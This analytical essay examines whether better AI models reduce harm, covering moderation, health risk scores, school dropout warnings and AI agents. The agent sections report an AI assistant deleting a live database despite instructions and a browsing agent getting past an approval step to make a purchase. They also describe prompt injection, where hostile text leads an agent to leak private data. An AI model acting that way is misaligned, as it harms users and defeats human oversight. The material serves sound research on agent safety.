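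Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth, or about 28,000 a day, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and its earlier reports. Over 660,000 of the fourth-quarter reports concerned inappropriate contact with children, including cases in which a child seemed to be in immediate danger. The published totals don't show how many reports gave police enough information to act or led them to a child. If investigators can examine only a fixed number of reports, many weak ones may delay the urgent ones, just as false flags delay a platform's own reviewers.

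The case for scanning for child exploitation content is that hardly anybody else will report it. People who exchange it have no reason to, and the children often can't. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of this content in the first half of 2026 and that its own systems found over 97 percent of it before any user reported it. If Meta had relied on user reports, as it now does for many lesser violations, it would probably have found much of this content later or not at all.

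The 97 percent is a share of what Meta found, so it leaves out everything that both its software and its users missed. In September 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified more than 300 paid advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that contained such material. Most showed a photograph of a child that someone had altered with AI, according to the group's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026). A newly altered image won't be on a list of known images. The advertisements reached over 29,000 people, and Meta took down about half of them before the group alerted it to the rest, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ran over 300 ads with suspected AI child abuse, NGO says* (2026).

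Meta has since introduced a language model to look for advertisements that seem harmless but lead to illegal material elsewhere, and the company now checks where advertisements send people. Since AI makes new abuse images easy to produce, companies will have to depend more on classifiers and less on lists of known images. Human reviewers will then have to establish where more of the flagged images came from before the company closes an account or calls the police.

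## When a better component does reduce harm

Reviewers on a busy social media platform find many more violations when the classifier raises fewer false flags, but only slightly more when it catches a larger share of the violations. One kind of model error can therefore limit a system's results much more than another. Testing for this requires changing the component while keeping everything else the same, then measuring how much the outcome changes.

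### A test for the limiting component

The accounting formula for wrongful actions shows what the answer depends on. Let *s* be the share of the harm that involves an error by the model, and *r* the fraction by which a new model reduces those errors. Let *k* be the combined change in the formula's other terms, such as the number of uses and the chance that someone acts on a flag. As a multiple of the old harm, the new harm is

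*H = (1 − s) + s × (1 − r) × k*

Suppose the model's errors contribute to 80 percent of the harm, and a new model halves them. If nothing else changes, *k* is 1 and harm falls by 40 percent. If use grows by half, harm falls by 20 percent, and if use doubles, harm doesn't fall.

Harm falls whenever use grows by a factor *k* that is less than 1 / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the fraction of errors removed. Use would have to grow tenfold to cancel a 90 percent cut in errors, so very large improvements are hard to undo. But even a perfect model would not remove harm that has other causes.

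The model is most clearly the limiting component when the system acts on its output automatically, how often people use the system doesn't depend on its accuracy, and the later stages work. Unlocking a phone with face recognition nearly meets these conditions. About 131 million Americans use face recognition every day for tasks such as this, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The phone compares each face only with its owner's, so there is no growing gallery of faces to search, and it acts on the result at once. If the software wrongly rejects the owner half as often, the owner will probably be locked out about half as often.

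A police search meets none of these conditions. Officers decide what to do with a match, and they may search more often when the software improves. Changing the threshold can also matter more than changing the model, as British police found in 2024.

### Cases where a fix worked or plausibly did

Many US health systems use a commercial risk score to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the score at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software predicted what each patient's care would cost, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

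Cost was a poor measure of need because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and cost $8,442 a year, while white patients had 1.2 and cost $7,540. The system therefore spent roughly $4,400 per illness on Black patients and $6,300 on white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

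Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a score without this gap by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, so about 29 of every 100 places went from white to Black patients.

The score was a limiting component here. A percentile cutoff fixes the number of people selected, so a better score changes who is selected without increasing use. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, however, the hospital only asked doctors to consider the programme, so a corrected score would have helped these patients only if their doctors responded to it.

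The illnesses in this study were real, but the change in selection was simulated, so the study doesn't show whether the newly chosen patients would have become healthier. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer's team later developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were much fairer and more accurate, but these improvements also describe the model rather than patients' health.

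Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020) points out that the original score predicted costs without bias, so an engineer who tested it against that target would have found little wrong. Before the score could be repaired, somebody had to ask whether the hospital should be predicting costs at all. The mistake was in how the organisation had formulated its problem, even though the repair was a change to the software.

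There is less evidence that another well-known repair reduced harm. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, one of the companies tested, then released a version that made fewer mistakes with darker-skinned people. This is good evidence that a public audit can get a company to fix a model. But the tests counted wrong labels and didn't measure their effects on people, so they can't show how much harm the new version prevented.

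Narayanan lists three more cases in which an organisation responded to a discriminatory algorithm. Meta corrected its algorithm for housing advertisements, and outside researchers measured who saw the advertisements, which is an outcome, but not who found a home. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, so it removed the component rather than improving it. Police in Durham, England, changed a tool for assessing the risk posed by people in custody because of concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan gives no figures for what happened to those people afterwards.

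### Better prediction or more places

Even when a better model would help, the same money might do more good elsewhere. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) makes this comparison for programmes that offer something useful, such as tutoring, to a limited number of people.

In the main version of the model, some people would benefit more than others, and their benefits follow a normal distribution. The organisation can help a fraction *α* of the population and chooses the people with the highest predicted benefit. Its predictions explain a fraction *γ*² of the variation in benefits. The prediction-access ratio is the gain from a small increase in *α* divided by the gain from an equally small increase in *γ*. When places are scarce, it is roughly

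*prediction-access ratio = γ / α*

Suppose a school district has 10,000 students and tutoring places for 200 of them, so *α* is 0.02. Its predictions explain 25 percent of the variation, so *γ* is 0.5 and the ratio is 25. Adding 100 places would then do about 25 times as much good as raising *γ* from 0.50 to 0.51. If that improvement in prediction cost $10,000, the 100 places would be the better purchase at any price up to about $250,000. The simple formula can overstate the ratio by up to a factor of four, which would lower that limit to a little over $60,000.

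This is because better predictions only improve the choice of the 200 students, while more places also help students who would otherwise get nothing. When the benefit is all or nothing, such as graduating or not, the ratio is usually even higher.

An agency may care more about finding the neediest people than about the total benefit. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, extend the comparison to this goal. They measure the share of the worst-off people whom the agency screens, for example by interviewing them. The table applies their formula to an agency looking for the neediest fifth of a population.

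| Change | People interviewed | Variation the model explains | Neediest people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 25% | 44% |
| Better prediction | 20% | 45% | 54% |
| More interviews | 40% | 25% | 69% |

Each change adds 20 percentage points, but the extra interviews find about 2.4 times as many additional people. The agency should therefore pay for interviews unless they cost more than 2.4 times as much as the better model. Improving prediction is most valuable when the model explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and the agency has just enough capacity to see everyone in need.

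Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues checked this against records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. Their model explained only 15 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is typical of such predictions. An office that used it to choose a quarter of jobseekers to interview would still have found 56 percent of those who stayed out of work for over a year. To find three-quarters of them, it would have had to interview about 40 percent of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to print on a sheet of paper found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the long-term unemployed, so an office might do better to use the tree and spend the savings on caseworkers.

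Both papers assume that selecting the wrong person does no damage. An unnecessary interview wastes an hour, but an unnecessary arrest can lead to someone losing a job or a home. Perdomo explicitly excludes actions that may harm people, because predictions can then also rule out people the action would hurt. In policing, expanding access would mean running more face searches, which would produce more false matches. The case for spending on access instead of accuracy is therefore strong for tutoring but doesn't carry over to arrests.

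### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted whether middle-school students would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 facts about each student to label them low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders.

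The software ranked students well. About 97 percent of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of the moderate-risk and under 70 percent of the high-risk students. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, it ranked them correctly 80 percent of the time.

The researchers compared students whose scores were just above or below the cutoff for the high-risk label to estimate whether the warnings helped. These students were nearly alike apart from the label, so the label would probably be the cause of any jump in graduation at the cutoff. Among 1,888 such students, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

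These results don't show that the system failed. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared one label with another, not the whole system with no system. A US government trial in 73 schools made that broader comparison for a similar system. After a year, it found slightly less chronic absence but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

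If the benefit was small, the predictions were probably not the main obstacle. The department advised but did not require schools to attend to high-risk students first. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), schools received no set instructions on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by their school and district would have directed help just as effectively, because race, gender and test scores add little to a prediction once the school is known. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was also "much more actionable". The researchers caution against applying their findings to places with a very different social and geographic make-up, such as New York City.

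The software also had a bias that an engineer could have corrected. Among students with an 80 percent chance of graduating, it gave white students a score of about 35 percent and non-white students about 60 percent. White students therefore looked more likely to drop out and would have come first in the queue for help. Correcting this could have raised graduation among non-white students only if coming first led to useful help, and the study couldn't establish whether it did.

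### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan doubts that it makes sense to call an algorithm fair. Fairness defined by a model's error rates has little bearing on what happens to people. Whether an institution treats people fairly depends on the whole decision system, so on this view it is a category error to judge that from statistics about the model alone.

One of Narayanan's examples is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Even if the rates had been equal, courts that used such scores to detain people before trial would still have been jailing them for crimes they had not committed, based on a prediction that is hard to challenge.

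Narayanan also cites a survey by Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. They concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing risk score can identify defendants who should be detained. Equal error rates would not resolve that objection, and they would not fix a hiring tool such as Retorio, which scored the same video of an applicant much higher after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

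These examples show that an institution can be unfair even when its model is fair. They don't show that repairing a model fails to help people, which is a separate question about cause and effect. Even if fairness is a property of the whole system, changing one component may still be the easiest way to make the system fairer, as seems to have been the case at the hospital.

Defenders of component fixes can reply that a model's errors are unusually easy to find and correct. Narayanan accepts that bias is easier to measure in one central system than across many separate human decisions. Researchers could compare Black and white patients who had the same risk score, but they would have struggled to make that comparison if hundreds of doctors had each judged risk privately.

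Correcting the errors is harder than finding them. Nigam Shah and Stephen Pfohl applied several fairness methods to models that predicted outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission. According to Stanford HAI, the methods made the models fairer by the chosen standard but less reliable. Shah says it may be "wishful thinking" to assume that correcting an estimate also corrects who receives help. Sometimes users can compensate for a known error without changing the model. For example, one common score overestimates the risk of heart disease for East Asian patients, so doctors often use a different cutoff when deciding whether to prescribe them statins.

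*Fairness May Backfire* (Yang, Chang and Chen, 2026) proves that when the decision-maker is allowed to consider group membership, the most accurate rule that meets a common fairness standard never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate. When this is not allowed, as is usual in US lending and hiring, the rule can lower both groups' rates.

Suppose a bank's applicants have one of two financial profiles. The first describes 60 percent of the advantaged group and 20 percent of the disadvantaged group, and the bank approves everyone who has it and nobody else. A regulator then limits the gap in approval rates to 20 percentage points. If lending to people with the second profile would lose a great deal of money, the bank's cheapest way to comply is to refuse half of those with the first. Approval rates then fall from 60 to 30 percent in the advantaged group and from 20 to 10 percent in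 the disadvantaged group, which halves the gap without making anyone better off.

A stronger reply to Narayanan is that some systems have no other safeguard. Narayanan would add explanations and appeals, but organisations resist these because they require staff, and organisations often automate decisions to save on staff. Vendors make this worse when they promise full automation and then, after an error, point to fine print requiring a person to make the final decision. Until someone pays for a real check, a less error-prone model may be the only protection people get. Reducing errors also helps when an appeal would come too late, as it does for a social media post that has already missed its audience.

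Outcome data are also often too limited to show that a fix failed. There are too few wrongful arrests after face matches to detect a halving, and the Wisconsin estimate is compatible with both a large benefit and none. Narayanan calls the link between a model's statistics and people's lives "nebulous", which may be partly because hardly anyone has measured it. The lack of data also weakens claims that a fix worked, including those for the health-risk score and Microsoft's classifier. Wisconsin ran its warning system for 11 years without systematically recording what schools did for the students it flagged, so even with a much better model, the department could not have told whether the students or the predictions had improved.

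## How AI agents in use turn small errors into harm

A face search or a credit-scoring model gives one result, and a person or a rule then determines what to do with it. An AI agent uses tools to complete a task through a series of actions, and each action can change the situation the agent faces next. An early mistake can make every later action wrong, and the agent may have sent an email or paid a bill before anyone notices.

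### The parts of an agent deployment

In 2026, several companies launched consumer agents that can send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The table shows the steps of a hypothetical task in which a user asks such an agent to book a hotel for a work trip and email the details to three colleagues.

| Part | In this task | How it can contribute to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each action | It misreads a date |
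| Instructions | The company's standing rules and the user's request | The user forgot to give a price limit |
| Tools | Browser, email, payment card | The booking site stalls and the agent pays twice |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without asking | It may spend any amount |
| Material it reads | Hotel pages, old emails | A page contains text written to mislead agents |
| Other agents | The hotel's own booking agent | The two agents settle on a room with no refund |
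| Person who approves actions | The user, who confirms the payment | The user confirms without reading |
| Recipients | The hotel and the colleagues | The colleagues buy train tickets for the wrong day |

A better model would misread fewer dates and might ask about the missing price limit, but it wouldn't stop a user from confirming without reading. A spending limit would cap the loss from several of these failures, including some that nobody had thought of.

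*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions three real failures that fit the table. An AI assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. A permission setting that blocked deletion would have protected the database whatever the model did. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, got past an approval step and made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice, which causes harm when the recipient follows it. Three incidents can't show how often agents fail or whether they fail less often than before.

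### How errors add up over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes an *n*-step task with probability *r*^*n*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising an agent's per-step success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37 to 90 percent. But if users respond by giving it 1,000-step tasks, its success rate falls back to 37 percent.

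People have good reason to give agents longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

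At that pace, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If users then gave agents tasks ten times as long, the agents would fail as often as before, but each failure would waste more work or leave more actions to undo.

The half-time standard is also too low for most uses. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at higher standards. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

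*success rate = 0.5^(t / T)*

where *T* is the 50 percent time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours would complete 80 percent of nine-hour tasks, 90 percent of four-hour tasks, and 99 percent of tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

The same formula is encouraging for tasks that stay the same length. The 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings after the 50 percent horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years when METR's doubling time was seven months. At the faster pace METR reported in November, the delay would be under two years.

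### Why steps are not independent

An agent can notice and repair its own mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in METR's horizon mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. If an agent errs on 1 percent of steps, repairing nine in ten of those errors cuts its effective error rate to 0.1 percent. It then completes 90 percent of 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent, assuming that any unrepaired error fails the task. Repair works best when the mistake is in a draft or a test version of some code, where the agent can fix it before it affects anyone, whereas an agent can't take back an email that somebody has read.

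Tasks also differ in how hard they are for a particular model. Ord has changed position on the constant failure rate, and concluded in 2026 that agents' failure rates fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates at different task lengths cannot show this. An agent might fail on 0.1 percent of steps in half of its tasks and on 3 percent of steps in the other half. It would then complete about 48 percent of 100-step tasks and 41 percent of 200-step tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the success rate for the longer tasks would be 48 percent squared, or about 23 percent. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it goes, even though its failure rate never changes within any task, because nearly all of its successes come from the easy half.

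Steps can also get harder because the task is long. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao asked for a certain number of steps or twice as many, and found that accuracy on the steps both versions shared was always lower in the longer one. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists the model had to refer to. A company that measures an agent on short tasks and extrapolates with *r*^*n* may therefore be too optimistic about long ones, though it may be too pessimistic if the agent is good at repairing its errors.

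The horizons are uncertain because they depend on estimates of how long people take. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some doublings are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours.

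### Success on tests and success at work

By Ord's formula, an agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 93 percent of three-hour tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did much better at checking on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80 percent success rate, the horizons people infer from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's.

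These comparisons are rough because the models and kinds of work differ, but METR's description of its tests gives reason to expect a gap in this direction. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success and are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that software can't score. The newest models haven't closed the gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

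The difference between the two figures matters more for harm than either figure alone. A manager who knows that an agent fails half the time will check its work, but one who has read about the 27 hours and expects it to succeed 93 percent of the time may not.

### Fewer broken rules, uneven reliability

In a success rate, a badly formatted answer and a deleted database each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues, a Princeton group that includes Narayanan, therefore measured several other properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

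One measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time is (2*p* − 1)², calculated for each task, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36. Scores remained low even for the newest models. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

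The overall reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over two years of releases, it improved slightly on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with failing tools, but many still did worse when a user reworded a request, which is a problem for a product that takes requests from the public.

Compliance with rules improved far more. The researchers checked whether agents on the airline tasks changed bookings without authorisation, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers persuade them to ignore the airline's policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often, and the most capable models from each company did best. Wrong amounts remained the most common violation for every model. The test covered only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the results.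 Still, this is the study's best evidence that better models would reduce harm, because a wrongly charged customer has lost money whether or not the agent finishes the rest of the task.

An agent's remaining unreliability matters more when nobody reviews its output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant for someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

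### Hostile messages at high volume

The faults in that study were accidental. An agent that reads email and web pages will also come across text that somebody wrote to make it misbehave, for example by sending private information to a stranger. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A version of the formula for wrongful actions gives the expected harm:

*harmful actions = items read × share that are hostile × chance the agent complies × chance nothing stops the action*

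A hypothetical consumer agent has ten million users and reads 50 messages or pages a day for each. If one item in a million is hostile, the agent encounters 500 hostile items a day. If it complies with 2 percent of them and nothing else prevents the harm, ten users are harmed each day. A new model that complies with 0.2 percent reduces this to one user a day, but if the product then gains ten times as many users, the number returns to ten.

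The sum is less reliable for attacks than for accidental errors. An attacker whose message no longer works can try another, and can send one that works to everybody. A model that complied with 0.2 percent of the hostile messages in a test might comply nearly every time with a particular message the test didn't include. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their experiments, so the fall in rule-breaking doesn't show that newer models resist attackers better.

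The last term in the formula doesn't depend on the model. An agent that can draft emails but not send them can't email secrets to a stranger, even if a message completely misleads it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined almost a million actions that agents took through its service for outside developers. About 80 percent came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8 percent of the actions seemed irreversible.

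That is still about 8,000 irreversible actions per million. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version, so the share is probably higher for consumer agents that send messages and spend money. Claude itself classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't tell which ones were tests. Some of the riskiest, including apparent thefts of data, were probably security exercises.

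### How approval habits change

Many deployments rely on a person to approve what the agent does. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires approval for every action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people who had used it fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 percent.

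Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Stepping in works well for software, because a programmer can test the code before anyone uses it, but it works badly for a purchase that has already gone through.

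People were also less involved in complex tasks, where the agent had more chances to go wrong. In Anthropic's data from outside developers, a human had some part in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step is hardly practical when a task has hundreds of them, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that many of those approvals would add little protection.

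Whether this relaxation cancels the gains from a better model depends on how good the checks were. The next table assumes 10,000 requests for approval. One in 100 of the old model's requests is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of the new model's, and users of the new model approve everything automatically.

| Harmful requests users caught before | Harmful actions, old model with checks | Harmful actions, new model without checks |
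|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 10 |

Careful users who stop checking when they switch to a model that makes a tenth as many errors end up with twice as much harm as before. Careless users who do the same become much safer, because their checks prevented little harm. A hospital or bank with good reviewers therefore has more to lose from automatic approval than a hobbyist who already approved everything.

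Some evidence suggests that less supervision can accompany better results. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These users are unusually expert, Claude judged which tasks succeeded, and a count of completed tasks doesn't include damage done along the way. Still, if the agent had succeeded only because people supervised it, its success rate should have fallen.

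Agents can also stop themselves. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps only if the agent stops at the right moments. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, newer models' average confidence matched their average success more closely than older models' did. But on the GAIA benchmark, newer models were no better at identifying which tasks they had got wrong, and some of the most recent were worse.

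Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its figures support a narrower rule that requires approval only for irreversible actions. If 0.8 percent of actions are irreversible, the agent would interrupt its user about once in 125 actions. A person might actually read requests that rare, provided the software can recognise which actions are irreversible.

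### When many users rely on one model

Users of the same model may run into the same errors, as job applicants can when many employers buy the same screening tool. The arithmetic so far leaves this out because it treats each user's errors as independent.

METR runs each agent several times on each task, much as if several users had asked for the same thing. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that across METR's data, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs had been independent. A user whose agent fails therefore can't count on a second attempt to succeed, and other users with the same problem can't count on the agent either.

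Errors can do more harm when they happen all at once, even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose a million people each have an agent that pays one bill a day, with an error rate of 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 people need help each day, and banks can plan for that. If the errors come from a rare change in a billing website that makes every copy of the model fail, nothing goes wrong for 999 days, on average, and then a million payments fail on the same day. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but no bank keeps enough staff for the second, so people wait longer for refunds and some miss their rent.

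Having one agent check another is also less effective when the two share weaknesses. If each agent misses 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, only 1 percent of errors get past both. But if they use the same model and miss the same errors, 10 percent still get past, and the second agent adds only cost and false confidence. A checker built on a different model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

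Better models fail at fewer tasks, which reduces this harm directly. They may also draw users from rival products, in which case the remaining failures would affect more people at once. METR's results show that failures coincide in tests. Measuring how often they have coincided in use, and how much harm resulted, would require records from many customers of the same company, which the company itself is best placed to collect.

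### What code review and repair can absorb

Other people usually have to handle an agent's work before it affects anyone. In software, a maintainer (a developer responsible for a project) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code people use. Agents have greatly increased the number of proposed changes. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, the proportion of projects with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to Anthropic.

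Many of these changes pass automatic tests but would be rejected by a project's maintainers. METR (2026) studied agents' answers to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems with automatic tests. The Decoder reports that four developers who maintain three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for some inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. Many of the rejected changes did not fix the underlying problem, so the objections were not only about style.

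The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. Today's models probably do better. The study contains weak evidence that maintainers' verdicts improved more slowly than the test scores, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. If so, anyone judging progress by the benchmark would have overestimated how quickly the agents' changes were becoming usable.

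Here the review prevented the harm, since a rejected change never reaches users. But reviewing takes maintainers' time, which doesn't grow with the agents' output. A hypothetical project can review 40 changes a week. People used to submit 20 a week, and 16 were good enough to merge.

| Situation | Submitted a week | Reviewed | Good enough | Merged | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 20 | 20 | 80% | 16 | 0 |
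| With agents | 100 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 60 |
| Agents that write twice as fast | 200 | 40 | 50% | 20 | 160 |
| Agents that write better code | 100 | 40 | 75% | 30 | 60 |

With agents, submissions rise fivefold, but merged changes rise by only a quarter. The maintainers are like overloaded content moderators in that sending them more work only lengthens the queue, whereas better code raises merged changes by half. The danger is that the maintainers respond to the queue by reading faster or trusting the automatic tests. If they merged every change that passed the tests, METR's estimate implies that they would otherwise have rejected about half of those changes.

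The same limit applies to whole organisations. If writing code takes 30 percent of a project's time and agents make it ten times faster, the project still takes 73 percent as long as before. It would take 70 percent as long even if the code were written instantly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with those measures because research has many other bottlenecks. People at the company still chose which results to pursue and when to release a system.

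In security, finding flaws faster than people can repair them can do harm by itself. Suppose AI agents find 300 flaws a month in widely used software and volunteer maintainers can repair 100. After six months, 1,200 known flaws remain unrepaired. With a model that finds twice as many, 3,000 remain, and attackers who use the same model are likely to find many of them. The better model reduces harm if it also writes repairs that maintainers can check quickly. Even then, every organisation that runs the software has to install the repairs, and its customers remain exposed until it does.

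## How to evaluate a whole deployment of AI agents

An AI agent can pass every test its developer runs and still harm people once customers, staff and attackers start using it. To find out, an evaluator has to measure what happens to people and compare that with what happens without the agent or with a different version of the deployment. Few published measures do this. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles such as fairness and privacy, mostly from papers published between 2017 and 2023. Of the fairness measures, 87.5 percent assess the model or its output.

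Measures of trust are the main exception. Almost all of them track how people respond to the system's output, but a customer can trust an agent that is about to wrongly refuse them a refund. The review covers academic papers, so companies may measure more in private.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the harms of AI into model, system and society levels. Speech recognition software, for example, makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English, which is a model-level problem. If a court uses the software for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and may affect a ruling, which is a system-level harm. At the society level, an evaluator would ask whether these speakers have lost access to justice over many cases. A researcher can measure the model's mistakes with recordings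 alone, but needs a court's cooperation to trace their effect on rulings, and years of records from many courts to see the effect on the whole group.

### Looking for hazards before release

A team can work out how harm might arise before anyone uses the system. One way is System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a control-based hazard analysis that Leveson developed with Thomas. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it for AI as PHASE in *From Silos to Systems* (2024). One of their cases is a Dutch system, still in development, that warns doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

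| Step | What the analysts do | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | List the losses to prevent, the conditions that could cause them, and the parts of the system the team can control | Losses include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. One hazard is a wrong diagnosis |
| 2. Control diagram | Draw who or what controls whom, and what information comes back | The software sends an alert, and the doctor decides whether to order a blood test |
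| 3. Unsafe actions | Ask when each action would be dangerous, for example if it came too late or not at all | The doctor orders the test too late, or the data team chooses the wrong clinical measurements |
| 4. Loss scenarios | Work out why that could happen, and write requirements to prevent it | The doctor doesn't understand why the alarm sounded |

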